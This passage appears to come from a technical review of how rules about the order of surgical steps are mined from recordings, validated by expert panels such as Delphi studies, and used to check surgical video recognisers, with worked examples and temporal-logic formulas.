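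The hilum is where the blood vessels enter the kidney. Aleph then looks for a more general rule by trying shorter lists of conditions. It might drop the condition about the suction device and test whether the rule still fits the examples. Once it has a rule, it sets aside the examples the rule covers and starts again with one of the remaining examples. Where no more general version fitted, the team kept the full rule.

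The paper itself states the converse, that if A follows mobilisation, then A has these actions and instruments. That version is useful for preparing instruments, but it does not follow from the rule above. Neither version requires the surgeon to do anything. A monitor would need a formula such as G((mobilise and X (not mobilise)) → X dissect), which requires dissection to start as soon as mobilisation ends. Someone would have to decide that this order is compulsory, since the recordings show only that it occurred.

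The experiments were small. The team excluded four of the nine videos because of missing data. After removing duplicates, it had 17 examples for training and 9 for testing. Two of the three kinds of rule tested on this split reached 100% accuracy. The other reached 71% and found only a third of the true cases, but it also reached 100% when the team repeatedly trained on four videos and tested on the fifth.

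A urologist then checked the rules that predict the next step and found that they held for the standard workflow. The paper identifies the urologist only as "MC", which matches the initials of a co-author, M. Catellani, so the check may not have been independent. The check also covered only the usual course of the operation, and a surgeon may sometimes safely depart from it.

### Mining five invented operations

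A small example shows how much a miner can learn from the order of steps alone. In the five invented gallbladder operations below, *view* again stands for the critical view, *free* means the surgeon separates the gallbladder from the liver, and *wash* means the surgeon rinses the field.

| Operation | Events in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | view, clip, cut, free |
| 2 | view, clip, wash, cut, free |
| 3 | view, wash, clip, cut, free |
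| 4 | wash, view, free, clip, cut |
| 5 | view, clip, cut, free, wash |

Five events allow 20 precedence rules of the form (not B) W A. A program can test each one and keep those that no operation breaks. Four remain:

- (not clip) W view
- (not cut) W view
- (not free) W view
- (not cut) W clip

No rule about washing holds in every operation, because operation 1 has no washing and operation 4 begins with it. No rule that one step must immediately follow another holds throughout either. In operation 2, for example, washing comes between clipping and cutting.

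A sixth operation has the steps free, view, clip, cut, in that order. The surgeon found the tissue around the duct badly inflamed and started at the far end of the gallbladder instead. This is a fundus-first dissection, one of the techniques that *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Nassar, Ng and colleagues, 2020) covers. The operation is legitimate, but it breaks the rule (not free) W view.

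If the miner keeps that rule, a monitor will report a violation in every fundus-first operation. If the miner drops it, three rules remain. The miner could also keep any rule that holds in, say, 80% of operations, as this one does. But the same threshold would keep (not cut) W clip even if one of the six surgeons had cut an unclipped duct, so the miner would treat a sensible change of technique and a dangerous mistake as the same kind of exception.

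More complicated formulas do not solve the problem, because a formula can fit all six recordings perfectly and still be too strict or too loose. One formula could list the six recorded sequences and reject everything else, including the harmless sequence "view, clip, cut, wash, free". The formula *true* accepts every trace, even one that starts with a cut. For this reason, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls learning from positive examples alone an ill-posed problem.

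*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) limits the size of the formula and looks for one as strict as possible within that limit. The recordings do not determine which limit is right. A low limit may allow only one precedence rule, a higher one allows all the precedence rules together, and a very high one allows a formula that lists every recorded sequence.

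Negative examples would help. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) describes the usual task as finding a small formula that all positive traces satisfy and all negative ones violate. If a surgeon marked the trace "view, cut, clip, free" as wrong, the learner would need a formula that excludes it. Of the four mined rules, only (not cut) W clip excludes it. Researchers cannot ask surgeons to make such mistakes on patients, so they would have to find recorded errors or invent the traces.

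### Frequent order and safe order

The rule (not clip) W view, which forbids clipping until the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety, holds in all six invented operations but would fail in many real ones. In *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of 169 videos from Sichuan, surgeons achieved the view in 18 of 99 operations without inflammation and 6 of 61 with it, excluding operations in which they went directly to a fallback procedure. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety* (Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues, 2024) reports that surgeons in Yemen achieved it in 31 of 97 operations. In *Critical View of Safety*, a study based on photographs, a single surgeon achieved it in 79.9% of 309 patients.

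A rule-mining program that keeps rules holding in at least three quarters of operations would probably keep "view before clip" for the single surgeon's recordings and reject it for the other two collections. The Sichuan study suggests one reason the view is so often missing. Of 105 surgeons who answered a questionnaire, 85 understood the basic concept, but only 5 knew all three criteria without error. An order of steps can therefore be common because many surgeons share a misunderstanding.

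An order of steps can also be common for reasons unrelated to safety. If surgeons trained in the same hospital all cut the artery before the duct, a mining algorithm will find a rule with no exceptions, but the log will not show whether that order protects the patient or is a local habit.

Adding outcomes to the log helps only if the log contains enough bad outcomes. *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* recorded no bile duct injuries, which its authors list as a limitation. The study also relied on operative notes, so some differences in how often surgeons achieved the view may reflect how those surgeons wrote their notes.

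Small collections of recordings are likely to miss rare emergencies. If an emergency occurs in one of every 300 operations, the probability that a random set of 50 contains no example is (299/300)^50, or about 85%. Finding none in 50 operations is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, the 95% upper confidence bound. Real collections may contain even fewer emergencies if hospitals or surgeons choose which recordings to share.

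Missing emergencies also allow opposite rules to fit the same log. If no trace contains bleeding, G(bleeding → F controlled) is true of every trace, and so is G(bleeding → G(not controlled)), which would require the surgeon never to control the bleeding. A miner that looks for the strictest short formula would return G(not bleeding), since it implies both. A monitor with that rule would report every bleed as a violation without specifying what should happen next.

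Simplifying a map can hide the few emergencies that a log contains. Wang and colleagues suggest using a more detailed map to look for errors, since an unusual gesture or unexpected coagulation may indicate a complication. They have not validated this, and a fundus-first dissection would also look unusual even when it was not an error.

### Video-language models as annotators

Larger collections need automatic labels, and video-language models, which learn from video and text together, could provide them. Yuan, Srivastav and colleagues describe an early example, PeskaVLP, in *Procedure-Aware Surgical Video-language Pretraining with Hierarchical Knowledge Augmentation* (2024). They trained it on about 300 hours of surgical lectures, with about 26,000 pairs of short clips and transcribed narration. The language model GPT-4 wrote a list of likely steps from each lecture's title, and the team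 used these lists to improve the noisy transcripts.

The model learns to give matching videos and texts similar numerical representations. It labels a new frame with the candidate phase whose description is closest to the frame. Without training on the test datasets, it labelled 45.1% of Cholec80 frames correctly and averaged 41.0% over four datasets. A model trained specifically on Cholec80 reached 90.3%.

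PeskaVLP also learns the usual order of steps. During training, Yuan and colleagues reversed the sequence of texts for a video and penalised the model unless the original sequence matched the video better. In one comparison, adding this training raised accuracy on Cholec80 from 43.4% to 45.1% but lowered it from 28.3% to 26.5% on a set of hysterectomies. They suggest that less routine operations in the training data may explain the drop. A preference for the usual order is a problem for rule mining because an order found in the model's labels may come partly from its training rather than the video.

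*A vision-language model and platform for temporally mapping surgery from video* (Kiyasseh, March 2026) presents Halsted, a much larger project. Kiyasseh, the sole author, works for Halsted AI, which offers the model on a commercial web platform with a free version. The dataset contains 658,268 labelled samples of short clips from 616 full videos, most of them from YouTube. The paper's summary describes these samples as over 650,000 videos. People labelled 25.7% of the samples by hand. Gallbladder removal accounts for 20 of the videos, with 2.5% of their samples labelled by hand.

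| What Halsted identifies | Number of categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 2 (suturing or dissection) | 99% |
| Type of operation | 16 | 91% |
| Action | 19 | 70% |

The 99% figure applies to labels that are too coarse for most rules about the order of actions, although the 19 actions include clipping and two kinds of cutting. The anatomical labels include "bile duct" but not the cystic duct or the cystic artery, so a rule about either of the latter would need additional labels.

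These accuracies also apply to video clips whose start and end were already known. When the model has to find an action in a longer video, its prediction counts as correct in the paper if the predicted and true time windows overlap by at least 10%. Such a prediction could still place the start of a clip after the start of the cut.

### Testing a recogniser with its own labels

Most of Halsted's labels come from an earlier version of the model. Kiyasseh trained the first version on hand-labelled clips and used it to label more videos one second at a time. He removed low-confidence predictions, merged adjacent predictions of the same action, and trained the second version on the enlarged collection.

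The second version matched 89% of the hand-made labels and 96% of the machine-made ones when identifying the type of operation and the step. The difference was not statistically significant, and Kiyasseh takes similar results as a sign that the two kinds of label are similar in quality. Another explanation is that the second version learnt the first one's mistakes and repeats them. Removing uncertain predictions may also have left clips that are easier to label. Kiyasseh acknowledges that some of the training labels may be wrong.

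The same problem arises when researchers mine rules from a recogniser's labels and then use those rules to test the same recogniser. Suppose a recogniser has learnt that the critical view normally comes before clipping, and labels *view* before every clip whether or not the surgeon exposed it. In most operations like those in Sichuan, that label would be false. A miner would still find that (not clip) W view always holds. The recogniser would then show no violations when tested, because the rule came from its own false labels.

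Recognition errors can also make the miner discard a good rule. If the recogniser often labels the first clip as a cut, many of its traces will start with a cut and break the rule (not cut) W clip. The miner will then discard this rule, which could have exposed the error.

If a rule was required to hold in every trace during mining, it will always pass on the recordings used for mining, even if their labels are wrong. On new recordings, a pass shows only that the recogniser's output follows the same patterns as before. A failure is more informative because it points to an unusual operation or to a labelling error that does not occur every time.

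Nakawala and colleagues avoided part of this problem by learning only from correct predictions. This requires human labels to show which predictions are correct, and it may leave out unusual operations if the network predicts them less accurately. A second recogniser offers little protection if it was trained on the first one's labels. Rules do not depend on the recogniser if they come from a textbook or from a Delphi panel, in which surgeons agree on a process model over several rounds of questionnaires.

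Even with an independent rule, people still have to label the test videos to show whether the surgeon broke the rule or the recogniser misread the video. In the Sichuan study, an AI system analysed the videos and expert surgeons corrected its output. This is faster than labelling from scratch, but an expert may leave a plausible machine label in place when it is wrong. Annotators who have not seen the recogniser's output avoid that risk.

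## How clinicians validate the rules

Surgeons can validate a rule without reading logic. Researchers can ask them to vote on a process model, compare the model with operations the surgeons have performed, or show them example sequences and ask which are acceptable. The vote is often a Delphi study, in which experts answer rounds of questionnaires without knowing who else is on the panel. After each round, the organisers report the group's answers and revise the questions so that the experts can reconsider.

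### The hysterectomy panel

*International expert consensus-driven surgical process model for robot-assisted hysterectomy* (Nyangoh Timoh, Galuret and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-round Delphi study with 35 surgeons from 10 countries, which ran from November 2023 to October 2024. The surgeons rated their agreement with the proposed phases, steps and paths, and an item passed if at least 75% agreed. The final model has 7 phases, 34 steps and 7 paths, which all centre on dissecting the uterine pedicles, the tissue that carries the blood vessels of the uterus.

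The model covers a standard patient, with a normal body mass index and a uterus that is not enlarged. In other patients, a surgeon may need an order of steps that is not in any of the seven paths. Any rule that a program computes from the model, as in Baxter and Jannin's work, has the same limit.

SPARS, a Rennes research project that studies sequences of events in robotic surgery, evidently ran the same Delphi study. According to the project's *Results* page from Inria, the French computing institute, the researchers based their first process model on interviews with one gynaecological surgeon. That surgeon's habits could easily have shaped the draft, so the panel's review was important. Panel members had more than ten years' experience of the operation. Thirty-five took part in the first round and 26 in the last.

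Agreement in such a panel shows that experienced surgeons from different hospitals recognise the steps and consider the order reasonable, but nobody compared outcomes, so it doesn't show that patients do better when surgeons follow one of the paths. Nine surgeons had also left the panel by the last round. If all 26 who remained answered a question, 20 votes were enough to pass it, which is 57% of the original panel, though the nine who left may have agreed too.

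High agreement on each item also doesn't guarantee that any surgeon accepts the whole model. If 33 of 35 surgeons accept each of the 34 steps, there are 68 rejections, enough for every surgeon to have rejected at least one step.

When rules are about order, voting on each one separately can even produce a contradictory set. Four surgeons might prefer the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC for the same four steps. Three of the four put A before B, three put B before C, three put C before D, and three put D before A, so each rule reaches 75%. In logic, the rules are (not B) W A, (not C) W B, (not D) W C and (not A) W D. If only one step can happen at a time, no step can come first, so an operation satisfies all four rules only if the surgeon does none of the steps. A panel that votes on complete paths avoids this problem, because each path is a single consistent order.

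A different panel can also reach a very different consensus on the same operation. In *International expert consensus on metric-based characterization of robot-assisted total laparoscopic hysterectomy (RATLH)*, Afonina, Advincula and colleagues (2025) consulted 28 experts from 13 countries to develop measures of surgical performance, and divided the operation into 20 phases and 116 steps. The two models may be compatible, since one may just divide the work more finely, but a recogniser trained on one set of labels can't check rules written for the other.

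Afonina and colleagues also list 134 errors and a further 56 that they class as critical, but no paths. For a monitor, a list of errors may be more useful than a list of steps, because each error is something that should cause a warning. Three experienced gynaecologists and a behavioural scientist drafted the list. The panel of other specialists then removed 4 errors and added 19 that the drafters had missed.

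Experts sometimes still disagree after voting. In *Development of an objective assessment tool for total laparoscopic hysterectomy*, a 2015 Delphi study of the non-robotic operation, 14 experts failed to agree on 20 of 76 steps in the first round. After rewording and a second round with the same experts, 12 steps still lacked consensus. It is reasonable to leave a disputed step out of a model, but a surgeon who performs that step has not necessarily made a mistake.

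### Asking about order with ProDeM

Researchers running Delphi studies of surgical processes have mostly asked experts which tasks belong in the model. *ProDeM* (Gonzalez-Lopez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for also asking them about the order of the tasks. The organisers first draw a flowchart from published descriptions of the procedure and divide it into fragments. The experts then answer questions about each fragment, such as whether the performer may skip or repeat a task.

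ProDeM produces flowcharts, but its five kinds of question about order also correspond to temporal formulas. The table shows these formulas for two tasks, A and B, in a trace with one entry per event.

| Pattern | What the experts accept | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | The performer may leave out A | None, but F A would be wrong |
| Choice | The performer does A or B, but not both | (F A or F B) and not (F A and F B) |
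| Parallel | The performer does both, in either order | F A and F B |
| Loop | The performer may repeat A | None, but a ban on a second A would be wrong |
| Sequence | The performer does A and then B | F B and (not B) W A |

The sequence row, like U, requires a step to happen as well as setting the order. A flowchart whose only arrow out of *clip* leads to *cut* excludes an operation that the surgeon abandons after clipping. The organisers will discover this only if they ask whether the surgeon may skip the cut.

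Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues tested the method on an injection of local anaesthetic near the nerves of the neck, used for shoulder surgery. After the first round, they included as many of the panel's suggestions as possible so that every expert could judge what the others did. From the second round on, they kept items with at least 75% agreement. They gave new items with between 50% and 75% agreement another round and dropped most items with less.

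| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who answered | 14 | 13 | 10 | – |
| Tasks in the model | 34 | 48 | 38 | 38 |

The team had decided in advance to run at most three rounds. All ten experts who finished agreed that the study was useful for reaching consensus, but the four who had left did not evaluate it.

All three published descriptions behind the first flowchart covered locating the nerves by ultrasound, electrical stimulation or both. The first flowchart had a branch for stimulation, but the final one does not. One panellist had commented that stimulation is unnecessary with ultrasound. That may well be right, but the model no longer covers the practice of an anaesthetist who still uses stimulation. Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues suspect that panellists favour the variants they use themselves, and they note that the rules for dropping items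 affect how many variants remain.

Letting panellists propose steps in the first round can help fill gaps in the list. In *'Making the Implicit Explicit'*, a Delphi study of caesarean section among South African experts, eight of the steps proposed this way reached consensus in the second round. Only three of the eight had come from more than one expert, so most experts had endorsed steps that they hadn't thought to mention. They may also simply have been agreeable, since the panel rejected none of the proposals as non-essential.

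### Comparing expert models with recorded operations

Surgeons may approve a model that doesn't match what they do. Inria's 2024 poster *Sequential Pattern Analysis in Robotic Surgery (SPARS)* describes a test for this mismatch. The researchers used four measures of distance to compare their expert-built model with 31 recorded hysterectomies by six surgeons, but the poster doesn't give the result.

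An earlier poster, Inria's *SPARS Sequential Pattern Analysis in Robotic Surgery*, has the line "48 surgeries, 100% phases, 50% paths" without defining the percentages. The 50% could mean that half of the operations followed a path in the model, in which case a monitor based on the model would raise an alarm in the other half. It could also mean that half of the model's paths occurred in the recordings, in which case every operation might have fitted the model and the remaining paths might be rare. The poster predates the end of the Delphi study, so the figure can't describe the final consensus model.

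*Expertise versus Data* (Boisaubert, Grivaud and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results for a related process, the anaesthesia team's work during keyhole repair of a groin hernia. It compares a model built with experts to one mined from the records of 204 patients in Nantes.

| | Expert model | Mined model |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 35 | 95 |
| Transitions between activities | 45 | 138 |

Boisaubert and colleagues conclude that the mined model largely contains the expert one, which describes the same process more abstractly. They report an overlap of about 84% in one direction and 10% in the other, but these percentages don't fit the published model sizes. If the mined model contained 84% of the expert model's 45 transitions, the two would share about 38, which is 27% of the mined model's 138 transitions rather than the reported 10%. The conclusion may still hold, but the figures need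 checking.

The mined model is also incomplete. It includes only 95 of the 144 kinds of activity in the records, because the researchers chose a setting that filters out infrequent behaviour. When an operation doesn't fit the expert model, the experts may have forgotten a variant, the surgical team may have made a mistake, or the record and the model may use different levels of detail. Someone with clinical knowledge has to look at the case to find out which.

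### Which warnings surgeons want

Even when it is clear how an operation should go, someone must still decide which departures deserve a warning. *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input* (Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 32 surgeons at an international course on keyhole surgery of the stomach and oesophagus. Seven were experts who had each done more than 100 robot-assisted oesophagus operations, and 25 were trainees. When asked whether they would benefit from a warning system, they gave an average score of 4.4 out of 5.

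The researchers had drawn up a list of eleven events with surgeons in Utrecht, and respondents could select as many as they considered relevant. The last column gives the researchers' view, where they stated one, on whether a monitor could detect the event from video.

| Event | Surgeons who selected it | Detectable from video? |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive force on tissue | 81% | No |
| Active energy source too near a vital structure | 75% | No |
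| Irregular tool movement | 75% | In principle |
| Instrument collision with a vital structure | 75% | In principle |
| Surgical material left in the body | 66% | Not stated |
| Active heat instrument outside the camera view | 63% | Not stated |
| Inadequate suture | 44% | Not stated |
| Bleeding not dealt with | 41% | In principle |
| Instrument moving out of the camera view | 34% | In principle |
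| Poor tissue stabilisation | 19% | Not stated |
| Incorrect use of the camera | 9% | Not stated |

The most popular warning needs force data from the robot, but the manufacturer doesn't give researchers access to the robot's sensors. The team went on to monitor one event in an operating room, an instrument leaving the view. It was the simplest event to detect, and its warning ranked ninth out of eleven in popularity.

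Experts selected 6.4 events on average and trainees 5.6. Gogoladze and colleagues suggest that experts may see a benefit in more warnings, but with only seven experts, the difference could easily be due to chance. People who attend a course on new techniques may also be unusually open to new technology.

When a high percentage of surgeons select an event, that supports the general topic more than any specific rule about it. The 26 surgeons who selected excessive force might disagree about how much force is excessive and whether the limit should be lower for tissue damaged by radiotherapy. None of the eleven events is simply two surgical steps done in the wrong order, so the survey can't show whether surgeons would want a warning when someone breaks a rule like "clip before cut".

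### Finding missing safeguards with deliberate mistakes

Surgeons can also examine what happens when someone on the team makes a mistake. Sandu, Borgo and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures (Extended Version)*, borrow a method from computer security for this. A security ceremony is a communication protocol that includes the people who take part in it as well as the computers. Their model of a cutting stage has a surgeon, an assistant and a nurse, who act in turn:

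1. The surgeon asks for clips.
2. The nurse hands them to the assistant.
3. The assistant applies them and tells the surgeon.
4. The surgeon cuts and tells the assistant.

Each person waits for the previous message before acting. The safety rule is that the surgeon may cut only after the surgeon has requested the clips, the nurse has provided them and the assistant has applied them, in that order. UPPAAL, a program that searches through the possible runs of a model, confirmed that the rule always holds if everyone acts correctly.

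The team then added mutations, which change what a person does in the model. In a skip mutation, someone leaves out an action or a message. In a replace mutation, someone sends the wrong message, such as saying the clips are not on when they are. The table shows how some possible mistakes play out in the model.

| Mistake | What follows | Is the rule broken? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant applies no clips and sends no message | The surgeon waits | No |
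| The assistant applies no clips but reports that they are on | The surgeon cuts | Yes |
| The surgeon forgets to ask, but the nurse provides clips anyway and the assistant applies them | The surgeon cuts | Yes, although the clips are on |

The second row shows a missing safeguard. In the model, the surgeon relies entirely on the assistant's message, so one false report is enough to make the surgeon cut without clips. A natural remedy is to have the surgeon look at the clips before cutting. The last row shows a fault in the rule, which requires the request even though the patient only needs the clips.

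Many mistakes would stop the model, as in the first row. To see the consequences, Sandu and colleagues also added "matching mutations", which let the other people carry on, for example by allowing the surgeon to cut without waiting for the message. The resulting violations can involve mistakes by two or more people, and the team warns that some make little sense in practice. UPPAAL prints only one violating trace for each rule, so surgeons who fix that violation may leave others in place.

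Clinicians have to judge whether a violation of the rules is actually a mistake. In one trace, the surgeon dissects the prostate's pedicle, which contains arteries and veins, before anyone has sealed the vessels with heat or pulled the neighbouring structures aside. Sandu and colleagues point out that this could be a legitimate shortcut if the pedicle was already visible and nothing was bleeding. Another rule requires the assistant to inspect the nerves that control erection, but a surgeon might reasonably omit this for a patient who already has erectile dysfunction.

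The model of the cutting stage is supposed to represent part of a prostate removal, but in it the surgeon cuts the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder. Surgeons cut the ureters when they remove the bladder, an operation the team had also watched, but normally leave them intact when they remove only the prostate. No UPPAAL search would reveal this discrepancy, because the safety rule does not specify what the surgeon cuts and its result is the same for any structure.

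These models are small. Sandu and colleagues analysed two stages of the operation separately, because a model of the whole procedure would have too many states for UPPAAL. They took the steps from a description of the technique published in 2000.

### The gauze rule

Formulas can mislead their readers even when they are short. Gogoladze and colleagues give this one as an example of how to express that a surgeon should not leave gauze in the wound:

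G(not(gauze U (suturing and gauze)))

It looks like a rule about a history, in which gauze goes in, stays there and is still there when the surgeon starts to sew. In fact it is equivalent to a much simpler rule:

G(not(suturing and gauze))

Suppose a trace breaks the simple rule, so that *suturing* and *gauze* are both true at some moment. Then the U formula is true at that moment, because its second condition already holds and there are no earlier moments to check. The original rule forbids the U formula from ever being true, so the trace also breaks the original rule.

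Now suppose a trace breaks the original rule. Then the U formula is true at some moment, so *suturing and gauze* must hold then or later, and when it does, the trace breaks the simple rule. The two rules therefore fail on exactly the same traces, whether finite or infinite. Both mean "never suturing while gauze is present", so the U adds nothing to the rule's meaning.

A surgeon can tell from a few example operations that this is the wrong rule, without needing the proof. The middle column shows the labels a recogniser would assign to the video.

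| What happens | Trace | Verdict | Gauze left behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon removes the gauze, then sews | gauze, neither, suturing | Pass | No |
| Tissue covers the gauze before the surgeon sews | gauze, neither, suturing | Pass | Yes |
| The surgeon presses gauze on a bleeding point while sewing, then removes it | gauze, both, neither | Violation | No |
| The surgeon puts in gauze after the last stitch and forgets it | suturing, gauze, gauze | Pass | Yes |

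The traces in the first two rows are identical, so no formula over these two propositions can separate the safe operation from the dangerous one. If *gauze* meant "gauze is in the body" instead of "gauze is visible", the second trace would correctly fail, but video alone can't show whether this is true once tissue covers the gauze.

A better rule might use the events *insert* and *remove*. The formula G(insert → F remove) requires a removal after every insertion, and it allows gauze during suturing. But if the surgeon inserts two pieces and then removes only one, the formula is satisfied with a piece still in the patient, because that removal comes after both insertions. The rule therefore has to count pieces, which a finite-state machine can do if its author fixes the maximum number in advance. Surgeons would still have to supply an exception, because they sometimes deliberately leave packing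 in place to control bleeding and remove it in a second operation.

### Choosing traces for surgeons to review

To compare two candidate formulas, a program can run their machines side by side and search for the shortest trace that one accepts and the other rejects. For (not cut) W clip and (not cut) U clip, any operation without a clip or a cut distinguishes them. The programmer can then ask a surgeon whether it is acceptable to stop before clipping, instead of asking which operator is right.

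Process models can also be used to generate traces. The SPARS team converted its model into a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens carrying data move from step to step. According to Inria, a simulation can then generate all the sequences the model allows, though the converted model is slightly harder to understand. Surgeons could check these sequences for any that no competent colleague would perform.

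Such a review would reveal only where a model is too permissive, because the model accepts every generated sequence. To find where it is too strict, surgeons need to see sequences that it rejects, preferably from real operations. For example, if a model omits fundus-first gallbladder removal, surgeons would not see that technique in the generated sequences, but they would notice it among the rejected recordings.

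Traces also have a weakness, because they omit most information about the patient. A surgeon reading "dissect, clip, inspect, withdraw" will imagine a case in which that sequence makes sense, and two surgeons may imagine different cases. Showing the video alongside the labels, or stating why the surgeon in the example withdrew, would at least ensure that they judge the same operation.

### Agreement on the critical view

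Even a correct rule gives different verdicts if surgeons label the same video differently. This is likely with the critical view of safety, because its criteria require judgements such as whether the triangle is completely clear of tissue. The Sichuan questionnaire provides indirect evidence, since so few surgeons knew all three criteria that two surgeons labelling the same video could be applying different definitions. Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap between hospitals in how often surgeons achieve the view.

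Simple percentages can hide the problem. Suppose two surgeons each label 100 videos and each finds the view in 18 of them, which is about the rate in the Sichuan operations without inflammation.

| | Second surgeon: view | Second surgeon: no view |
|---|---|---|
| **First surgeon: view** | 9 | 9 |
| **First surgeon: no view** | 9 | 73 |

In this invented example they agree on 82 videos, which sounds good. But two people who each picked 18 videos at random would agree on about 70 of them, mostly because both would usually answer "no view". Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

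(0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.39

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. In the table, at least one of the two labelling surgeons found the view in 27 videos, and both found it in 9. If the operating surgeon clipped the duct in every video, the verdict under the rule (not clip) W view could depend on who did the labelling in 18 of the 100 operations.

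The rule also depends on when the view appears. Two surgeons might agree that an operation achieved the view, but one might place it just before the first clip and the other just after. A study with one label per video would count this as agreement. Separate, timed labels for each criterion would show whether surgeons disagree about the anatomy, the definition or the timing.

### Normative and descriptive rules

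A panel needs to know whether it is approving a normative rule or a descriptive one. The rule (not clip) W view is sensible as a norm, but the low rates in Sichuan suggest that it is false as a description of how surgeons operate. When a monitor reports that an operation has broken a normative rule, the surgeon may have departed from good practice. A mislabelled video is a more likely explanation when a sequence breaks a well-tested descriptive rule, because the sequence lies outside everything surgeons are known to do. Using the normative version to correct a recogniser's labels could erase the departures that a monitor should find.

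Questionnaires don't always separate what clinicians should do from what they do. ProDeM asks experts how far they agree that a task "should be part of the process model". One anaesthetist might agree because they think everyone should perform the task, and another because many colleagues do. The hysterectomy model also combines the two, since its seven paths reflect the variety of real practice but were approved by experts in a vote on a standard operation.

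It would help to ask clinicians whether competent surgeons ever do something and, separately, whether they should. For an unusual but safe order of steps, clinicians would answer yes to the first question and perhaps have no clear answer to the second. For a common shortcut that experts disapprove of, they would answer yes to the first and no to the second. A descriptive model can then allow both, while a normative model excludes only the shortcut. Each rule should also specify which patients it applies to, because an order that is good practice for a standard uterus may be impossible with an enlarged one.

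### Why engineers should question the experts

Sandu and colleagues watched operations and discussed them with surgeons, and found that much of a procedure exists only in the minds of the surgical team. Surgeons who have done an operation hundreds of times no longer notice many of their own decisions. A software engineer doesn't know what surgeons find obvious and has to ask, because a formula must cover every possible sequence of steps.

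For "clip before cut", the engineer would have to ask what may happen between clipping and cutting, whether one clip is enough, what the surgeon does if a clip falls off, and whether the operation can end without either event. The precedence rule misses a clip that falls off, because the rule's state machine stays in the Cleared state for the rest of the operation. For gauze, the engineer should first ask how anyone knows that it has come out.

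Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues found it crucial that the modelling team included clinicians, who chose suitable sources and interpreted the panel's comments. Without that help, an engineer may turn a remark about one patient into a rule for all patients.

Engineers can also bias surgeons' answers by asking leading questions. A surgeon who is asked "The clip comes directly before the cut, doesn't it?" may agree without realising that "directly" will become the operator X ("next") in a formula. An open question such as "What might you do between the clip and the cut?" lets the surgeon mention an inspection, which a rule requiring the cut to come immediately after the clip would forbid.

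## Testing and constraining video recognition with rules

Rules about the order of surgical steps can be used to test both surgeons and video recognisers. If the surgeon in a test video clipped before cutting but the recogniser's labels put the cut first, the labels are wrong. Developers can count such violations, train the recogniser to avoid them, or restrict its output to label sequences that follow the rules.

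### Equal accuracy, different order

Suppose an operation is divided into 20 moments, and the rules allow the label to change only from *dissect* to *clip* and from *clip* to *cut*. The table compares three invented predictions with what the surgeon did. Accuracy is the share of moments with the correct label.

| | Labels in order | Accuracy | Forbidden changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual operation | 10 dissect, 5 clip, 5 cut | – | 0 |
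| Late boundaries | 11 dissect, 5 clip, 4 cut | 90% | 0 |
| Forbidden order | 4 dissect, 1 cut, 5 dissect, 5 clip, 4 cut, 1 dissect | 90% | 3 |
| Legal but wrong | 1 dissect, 1 clip, 18 cut | 30% | 0 |

The "late boundaries" and "forbidden order" predictions each get two moments wrong, so they have the same accuracy. "Late boundaries" marks the first clip and the first cut a moment late. "Forbidden order" puts a cut in the middle of the early dissection, which would be alarming if it were true. The prediction in the last row has no violations but is wrong 70% of the time, so developers need to measure both accuracy and rule violations.

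The result also depends on whether a check counts broken formulas or forbidden changes from one step to the next. A formula such as (not cut) W clip, which forbids cutting before the first clip, is either true or false of a whole trace, so a prediction with 50 stray cuts before that clip breaks it only once. If each stray cut has dissection on both sides, the same prediction contains 100 forbidden changes, one into and one out of each cut.

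Each count assumes that the surgeon followed the rules. If annotators recorded a real early cut, a recogniser's output that includes it is correct even though it violates the rule. Developers therefore need to know how often the recogniser reports violations that the annotators did not record, and how often it misses violations that they did record.

### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers rarely publish such counts. Özkurt and colleagues reviewed the scores that studies report for phase recognition on Cholec80. The most common are accuracy, precision (the share of moments labelled as a phase that belong to it) and recall (the share of a phase's moments that are labelled as that phase). None of the scores in their comparison table is a count of broken ordering rules. They found that 46% of studies justify their choice of scores by citing earlier papers, and 38% give no reason. They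 report 50 studies, but their table has only 34 rows, some from the same study, so these percentages may not be exact.

Accuracy gives every moment the same weight, which favours long phases. If clipping and cutting takes up 5% of a video, a recogniser that never detects it can still reach 95% accuracy. Özkurt and colleagues warn that short phases can matter most for safety.

Some studies also ignore errors close to a change of phase. The published programs that do this allow ten seconds, and none of the papers explains why. This tolerance raised the accuracy of one recogniser, TUNeS, on Cholec80 from 92.2% to 93.9%. It is reasonable where even experts would disagree about the boundary. But as Özkurt and colleagues point out, a label ten seconds late may be useless if a warning has to arrive before the surgeon clips a duct.

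Online recognisers now label about 92% of Cholec80 correctly, up from 82% in 2016. *DSTED* reports 91.1%, and *Stabilizing Temporal Inference Dynamics for Online Surgical Phase Recognition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.5% with an improved version of the SKiT recogniser. Hysterectomy is harder to label. On AutoLaparo, a set of 21 hysterectomy videos, the same two papers report best results of 84% and 86%.

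Liu and colleagues also report the Edit Score, which compares the order of the predicted blocks with the true order and ignores their lengths. It counts how many blocks a program must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the number of blocks in the longer sequence, and converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect. In the table above, the prediction with late boundaries and the legal but wrong prediction both score 100, while the prediction with the forbidden order scores 50.

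SKiT's original version had an accuracy of 91.9% on Cholec80 but an Edit Score of only 19.5. A recogniser that found all seven blocks of an operation in the right order but added 29 false ones would get about the same score.

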